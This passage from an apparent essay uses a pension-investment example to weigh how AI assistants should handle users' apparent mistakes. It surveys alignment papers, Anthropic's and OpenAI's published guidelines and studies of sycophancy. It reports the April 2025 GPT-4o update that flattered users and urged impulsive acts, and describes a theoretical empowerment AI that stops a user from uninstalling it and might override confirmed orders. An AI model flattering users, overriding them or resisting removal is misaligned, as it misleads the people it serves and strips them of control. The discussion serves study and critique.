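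Someone also has to decide which beliefs count. The belief in the guarantee obviously does, but the woman may also believe that beating her brother will please her for years, which is a factual prediction that could be false. If the designers count that belief, the assistant has to investigate her emotional life, and if they don't, they assume that such errors don't matter enough to correct. The constraint also measures error against "an appropriate evidential standard", which is easy to find for a government guarantee but hard for the pleasure of winning. So the rule contains a theory of error, though a small one when the errors are about shares.

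*Constructive Alignment* also limits how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline, which could keep the assistant from telling the woman the truth. Learning it might make her switch from the shares to the funds within a minute. That is a large and sudden shift if the baseline is an assistant that says nothing, but no shift at all if the baseline is a competent human adviser, who would have told her the same thing. The paper leaves the baseline to be chosen for each setting, and acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for preferences that come from addiction or discrimination.

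### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy someone's preferences. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow "the normative ideal of a good assistant". The people with a stake in each role would negotiate and agree on its standards.

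People in different roles would already respond differently to the pension order. A broker who only carries out instructions would buy the shares. A financial adviser would ask about the woman's income and warn her, perhaps in writing. A friend might spend a week trying to talk her out of it. A trustee managing her money could refuse. Each could act properly without knowing whether she was envious or merely liked risk, because their duties depend mostly on their relationship with her.

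Those duties probably reflect much experience with error. Advisers ask clients what they plan to live on because clients sometimes forget to consider it, and a profession can learn to ask the question without explaining why people forget. An AI that copied the adviser's norms would have a checklist based on many past mistakes, which is less than a theory of error but may be all it needs for ordinary investments.

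A general assistant, however, can take any of these roles. The woman might tell it, "Stop advising me and just be my broker." Perhaps she is entitled to do that, just as she could leave her adviser and call a broker. But a good adviser might think she was changing the assistant's role only to avoid the warning. Until people agree on norms for switching roles, the assistant has to decide whether the switch is itself a mistake.

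### Keeping many goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe an AI that forms no view about what a person actually wants. It tries to keep many possible goals within her reach, whichever of them she turns out to have. They measure her power, I, as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is roughly the chance that she would achieve the goal g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they suggest 2, which favours goals she can reach reliably. A choice between two certain successes gives her 1 bit of power, while four goals that she would each reach half the time give her none.

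Suppose there are five things she might want, and ignore the discount for delay:

| Possible goal | Money not yet invested | Money in funds | Money in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in her flat today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Live on the pension from spring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Help her son | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Move to the coast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Be richer than her brother | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Power in bits** | **1.88** | **1.78** | **1.00** |

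She has the most power before she commits, because she can still choose the funds for some goals and the shares for another. The assistant therefore has a reason to slow down a purchase that would be hard to undo. But her power is 1.88 bits only if the assistant is willing to buy the shares. If it would always refuse, she could never become richer than her brother, and her power would be 1.78 bits from the start.

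In a simple model by Heitzig and Potham, the AI asks for confirmation and eventually obeys because it has committed in advance to doing so. That commitment is essential in the pension example. After she confirms the order, the funds would leave her with more power than the shares would, so an assistant that recalculated at that point would have a reason to override her.

The result can also depend on which goals are listed. With six more goals that only great wealth could achieve, such as owning a racehorse, the shares give her 1.81 bits and the funds 1.78. Heitzig and Potham want the list to be broad enough to cover every state of the world, and hope to draw it from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They acknowledge that a convenient choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

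### How often to ask for confirmation

The same model shows how many times the AI should ask before it obeys. She wants one of two actions and names the wrong one at a rate ε each time. If her answers agree, the AI acts. Otherwise she starts again. Each step reduces the value of success by a factor γ. With k answers in total, the discounted chance that she gets what she wants is

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

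With γ at 0.99, the formula gives:

| How often she slips | Obey at once | Ask for one confirmation | Ask for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.985** | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | **0.856** |

An assistant should obey a careful person immediately and check with a careless one before acting. Heitzig and Potham point out that the best number of confirmations to ask for can fall again at very high error rates, because the person becomes likely to reject a correct order by mistake.

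The calculation works because the woman's slips are independent. If she clicks the wrong button once, she will probably click the right one next time. But if she believes in the guarantee, she will confirm the order as often as the assistant asks, and her consistency will look like proof that she means it. The procedure therefore fails to catch a mistaken belief, which is the kind of error that matters most in her case.

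Heitzig and Potham's empowerment approach depends on a model of human error throughout. Their AI has to know how a person would behave if she had any given goal, including how often she would fail, even though it does not know her actual goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a model a planner. The approach has the advantage of not having to infer her reward function, but it assumes that the planner is already known. Their AI also provides the means for self-harm only if it expects that she will probably not harm herself, so it has to predict her mistakes before it decides what to offer.

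Another drawback of the design appears in one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where the AI usually lets a person pause it but prevents her from destroying it, because she would then permanently lose its help. The pension assistant might likewise let its user silence it for an evening but block her from uninstalling it. The paper is theoretical and leaves scalable estimates and empirical tests to later work, so nobody yet knows how such an AI would treat real people.

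### More friction as the stakes rise

An assistant can respond to high stakes by adding friction, such as a question or a delay, while still letting the woman have what she ordered. Suppose a question costs her £2 worth of time. The assistant should ask it if the losses it prevents are worth more than that on average:

| Order | Loss if a mistaken order goes through | Ask if the question would stop at least |
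|---|---|---|
| A £50 train ticket | £10 | 1 mistaken order in 5 orders |
| A £2,000 sofa | £500 | 1 in 250 |
| A £200,000 pension investment | £100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

In the pension case, the assistant hardly needs to know anything about human error, because almost any plausible rate of mistakes would justify the question. This is the best argument for deciding by stakes, and it explains why a bank can sensibly question a large transfer without a theory of why customers make mistakes.

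The argument for adding friction when stakes are high does not extend to overriding her, because high stakes are not evidence of who is right. A question costs £2 whatever the size of the order, but a mistaken override costs more as the order gets larger. If buying the wrong thing would cost her £100,000 whether the assistant wrongly obeyed or wrongly overrode her, it would have to be more than 50% sure that she was mistaken before overriding was better than obeying. The same threshold would apply to a £10 loss.

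Better friction also requires more knowledge. In another example from Critch and Krueger, the head of a law firm receives a long email from a company she has wanted as a client. She misses the last line, in which the company asks whether she might take it on, and replies only with thanks. Her assistant guesses what has happened and suggests that she read the email again. This works because he has an idea of where her attention went. If he had only asked "Are you sure?", she might have just thanked the company again. Likewise, an assistant that suspects the woman has forgotten next year's rent can ask about it.

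### Choosing steps that can be undone

When an AI is unsure what someone wants, *Constructive Alignment* recommends protecting her future options instead of committing her to its best guess. For the pension, the assistant could suggest buying £10,000 of shares now and the rest over several months. It could also hold the order for a day. These steps are easier to reverse than putting everything into the shares or locking the account to stop her from doing so.

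But whether a step is reversible depends on what she cares about. She can sell the shares tomorrow, but if the price has halved, selling them will not bring the money back. If the price doubles while the assistant waits, she can't recover the missed gain either. Which loss she minds more may depend on whether she wants security or likes risk. To call the delay safe, the assistant has to assume that missing a gain is less serious than suffering a loss, which many people believe but she may not.

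Extreme caution doesn't remove the problem. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to let an AI act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, whatever preferences the person might have or develop. The paper predicts that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. The assistant could not buy the shares, because she might want security, and it could not buy the funds, because she might want the shares. So it would leave her pension in cash, where inflation would slowly reduce its value.

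### Choices that no institution has met

These procedures work best when many people have already made similar choices. The woman who wants to spend her pension on a lifelong subscription to an AI that imitates her dead mother would pass a capacity test. She can understand the contract, weigh the price and explain why she wants the subscription. The test also covers reasonably foreseeable consequences, but nobody can foresee much about the effects of 20 years with such an AI.

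The other rules have similar gaps. An assistant can correct a false belief that the mother is somehow alive in the machine, but it has no reliable evidence on whether the conversations will comfort the user or keep her grieving. *Constructive Alignment* recommends caution where evidence is limited, so its rule on factual errors has little to apply to here. The nearest human roles suggest different norms, since a bereavement counsellor would want her to need less help over time and an entertainer would want her to come back. An empowerment calculation would require predicting how she would pursue her goals after years of daily contact, which nobody has observed.

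Considering reversibility helps more. The assistant could suggest that she buy one month instead of a lifetime, keep most of the pension where it is and set a date to reconsider. A monthly contract leaves her more room to correct a mistake, and the assistant can see this without predicting what the mistake will be. She could also write down now what would count as a bad result, such as seeing less of her friends, before the machine has time to influence her answer.

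Even a monthly contract can become hard to leave. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain, and that past investment makes people persist in failing plans. After five years, the woman may renew because the imitation is good for her, or because the five years have changed what she wants. In the second case, she could still cancel, but she would no longer be deciding with the preferences she had when she signed up. The note she wrote at the start would help her see the change, but neither she nor the assistant could tell from it whether the change was a mistake.

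## What current AI systems are told to do and how users respond

People already ask AI assistants about their savings, marriages and illnesses, so companies have had to decide how the assistants should respond to choices that look like mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released the document in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, for example to rank possible answers. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, covers ChatGPT and the models OpenAI offers to developers.

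### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic gives Claude few fixed rules. It prefers to list considerations and let Claude weigh them as an experienced professional would. These include the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and the user's long-term flourishing, which may conflict in the pension case.

When they do, Anthropic usually sides with the user's right to decide. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. If someone takes up a legal but very dangerous activity, or starts "a risky personal venture", Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. Putting a whole pension into one company is surely a risky personal venture, so Claude would probably warn the woman and then help her, even if it expected her to regret it.

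Anthropic also compares two financial advisers. One moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked, and the other does so because the client told him to. Anthropic considers the first more culpable, and generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own initiative. This makes overriding harder to justify. If harm that an assistant caused on its own initiative counted twice as much, it would need to be more than two thirds sure of the woman's mistake before overriding her, instead of more than half. (Anthropic gives no such numbers.)

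The constitution's clearest test for error concerns people who rely on Claude. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can write it for her. But if she has said she wants to get better at programming, writing everything for her might not serve her.

Anthropic doesn't specify how long the person should reflect, or what she should know when she does. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the constitution, has argued that different ways of idealising a person could give different answers. This matters less here than it would in a general rule for overriding people, because Anthropic applies the test only to reliance on Claude and doesn't, for example, tell Claude to block any purchase that a calmer buyer would reject.

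Claude is supposed to draw on what people have learned about being good company. Anthropic observes that people often see flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising and some kinds of paternalism as disrespectful. This approach is close to the proposal that an AI should follow the norms of a good assistant. Claude can avoid flattering a user without knowing why flattery misleads people.

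### One answer for a thousand people

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, then choose the best response to all of them. It uses the exercise mainly for questions that a few people might ask for harmful reasons, such as which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. The exercise also works for messages from people who may be harming themselves by mistake.

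Suppose 1,000 people send the pension order. In an invented breakdown, 300 believe in the guarantee, 200 have forgotten next year's rent, 100 want to beat a relative and 400 like the risk:

| Response | Whom it could help | What it costs the 400 who like the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the shares and say nothing | Nobody who is mistaken | Nothing |
| Mention that there is no guarantee, ask about income, then obey | 500 | Half a minute each |
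| Refuse | Up to 600 | They have to find a broker |

The second response looks best unless the 100 envious people stand to lose an enormous amount and refusal would stop them. Claude can reach that conclusion without working out which kind of person it is talking to, but it needs a rough idea of how common each mistake is. Someone also has to decide whether the 100 are mistaken at all.

The warning should be short. Anthropic's examples of bad behaviour include excessive caveats, unsolicited lectures and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions. Users can also switch off some of Claude's caution. For instance, someone who only wants to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, and it can agree if there are no signs of risk.

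Companies that build products on Claude have less freedom to remove protections meant for users. They may limit the topics Claude discusses, but Anthropic does not want it to follow instructions to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. A share-dealing company could therefore restrict Claude to taking orders, but presumably could not have it stay silent when a customer wrongly believed there was a guarantee.

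### Refusing openly

Claude can still refuse a request. Anthropic wants it to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", so it must admit it is not helping but need not give its reasons. It may not deliberately do a poor job and present the result as its best. Claude could therefore decline to buy the shares, but it could not secretly put the woman's money into bonds and tell her it had bought the shares.

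If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to stop what it is doing, Claude should stop and voice any disagreement rather than ignore or undermine the instruction. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because training may have left it with mistaken views that it cannot detect. An assistant's confidence that a user is wrong could be mistaken for the same reason, but in that case Anthropic relies mainly on respect for the user's choices.

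### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "a tool designed to empower users and developers". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It ranks instructions by authority, starting with its own root-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override. System-level instructions come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that anyone above can change.

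OpenAI does not want this respect for users to become flattery. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version, under which the assistant "may politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". The Decoder reported that OpenAI hoped its models would act as a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise.

"Best interests" is a vaguer test than endorsement on reflection. It could mean what the woman would want if she knew the facts, or what would leave her better off regardless of what she wanted. The difference matters little while the assistant is only pushing back, since she can ignore it, but would matter a great deal if the assistant could act on its view.

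Later revisions address some specific errors. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the imaginary guarantee. In October 2025, it extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or might harm them.

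In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, which are systems that act in the world as well as talk. Under these rules, an agent should stay within limits the user has agreed to. It should also prefer steps that can be undone, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones.

### Where the two companies might differ

In the pension case, both companies' rules would probably lead an agent to warn the woman and then buy the shares. Both also give the agent some reason to hesitate. OpenAI's preference for reversible steps might lead its agent to suggest buying the shares in instalments. Anthropic does not want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even when someone asks it to. A cautious Claude might apply that to a ruined pension and decline to place the order itself, while accepting that the woman may place it elsewhere. But the passage on risky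 personal ventures, which would favour placing the order, seems to me closer to her case.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines differ more clearly when the woman wants to spend her pension on an AI that imitates her dead mother. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages its models from behaving in ways that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is root-level, so she could not waive it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and lets companies offer relationship personas within the bounds of honesty. If she had thought hard about it and still wanted to talk to the imitation every evening, Claude would have more reason to go along with her.

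Anthropic does set limits. Claude should show that it cares about her having other sources of support, and should break character if the role-play seems to be harming her. The decision is then Claude's again, because it would have to judge whether a widely shared way of grieving had become harmful.

OpenAI's approach protects people whose reflection has already been shaped by the AI they depend on, but it also overrules people who have thought clearly and want its company. Anthropic's approach respects those who have thought clearly, but Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, and the person may be unable to correct the guess.

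### Whether the models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models follow the company's published rules, the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations, each designed around one of 225 clauses in the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

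| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models followed the rules more often, though the best of them still failed about one time in nine. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test weights trivial and important rules equally.

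The test provides little evidence about pensions. It has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, most of them simple and friendly, and it doesn't cover agents. OpenAI also wrote the rules, trained the models and supplied the grader, although people checked the scoring instructions against answers they had labelled themselves.

A pass doesn't show that an answer served the user. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else. The user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, but the model passes only if it writes just one.

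Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to report departures from it in the documents it publishes with each model.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model try too hard to please. The model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

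Users had unintentionally helped to cause this. ChatGPT lets them rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the new signal from users' ratings had weakened the other reward models, programs that score answers during training.

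Before the release, a few of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for flattery. The company also ran A/B tests, in which some users got the new version and others the old one, and users liked the new one. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' unease.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. An invented example shows what that could change. Suppose an assistant can answer the pension order by praising the woman's boldness or by telling her that there is no guarantee:

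| Answer | Approve immediately | Approve a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80% | 35% |
| The truth about the guarantee | 60% | 70% |

Training on immediate approval alone would favour praise. If developers average the two columns and give the immediate one a weight of *w*, the truth scores higher when

60w + 70(1 − w) > 80w + 35(1 − w)

which holds for any *w* below about 64%. The developers wouldn't have to stop using the thumbs, only to balance them with something slower.

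But the second column still measures approval, just a year later, and the share price may influence it. If the shares had doubled, the people who had been praised would be delighted, and that column would also show more approval for praise.

### People who liked the advice that misled them

The GPT-4o episode shows that flattery can win approval, but it doesn't show how flattery affects people. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested those effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

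They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a flattering model came away more convinced they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose model didn't flatter them. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

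Because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the models at random, the flattery probably caused these differences. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the model that left people less willing to make peace. Still, the experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised or were glad they had.

It also can't show which participants were wrong. Someone whose sister has been stealing from her may be right not to apologise, and an adviser who tells her so is not flattering her. A model that agrees with everybody must mislead some of them, since both sides of a quarrel can ask it for advice. But an observer can't say that a particular woman was wrong to stay angry without knowing what happened and what she cares about.

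In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live.

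A rate of one in 1,000 still matters at scale, since it means 1,000 of every million conversations. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, just as Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to flattery.

The ratings changed in some of the cases where the user seemed to have acted on what Claude wrote. For example, people who had sent a message that Claude drafted sometimes regretted it and wrote that it had not sounded like them. Users who had adopted a false belief tended to keep giving favorable ratings even after acting on it. That makes sense, because unlike the people who regretted their messages, they had not noticed anything wrong. An assistant that waited for complaints would therefore discover some errors and miss others.

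### Asking people what they would like to want

If users' approval depends on when and how they are asked for it, developers could instead ask what users wish they preferred. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues did this before chatbots were common, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They built one recommendation system that learned people's actual preferences and another that learned their ideal ones, then tested both on 6,488 people.

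People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideals. But they felt better off, thought their time had been better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So a company that chose between the systems by counting clicks would have rejected the one that left its users feeling better off.

This is more encouraging than the results on flattery, because here serving people's considered aims also won their approval. An assistant could take the same approach with the woman who wants to beat her brother. Before any order arrives, it could ask what she wants from her money, and later remind her of her answer.

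Khambatta and colleagues' experiment showed that the two kinds of preference led to different results, but not that ideal preferences are the correct ones. The participants who felt better off were judging themselves by the ideals they had just stated, and people may state ideals that they think they ought to have. A man who says he wishes he read more philosophy might be describing his father's values rather than his own. Concluding that the clicks were mistaken and the ideals were right would require a standard other than the clicks and the ratings.
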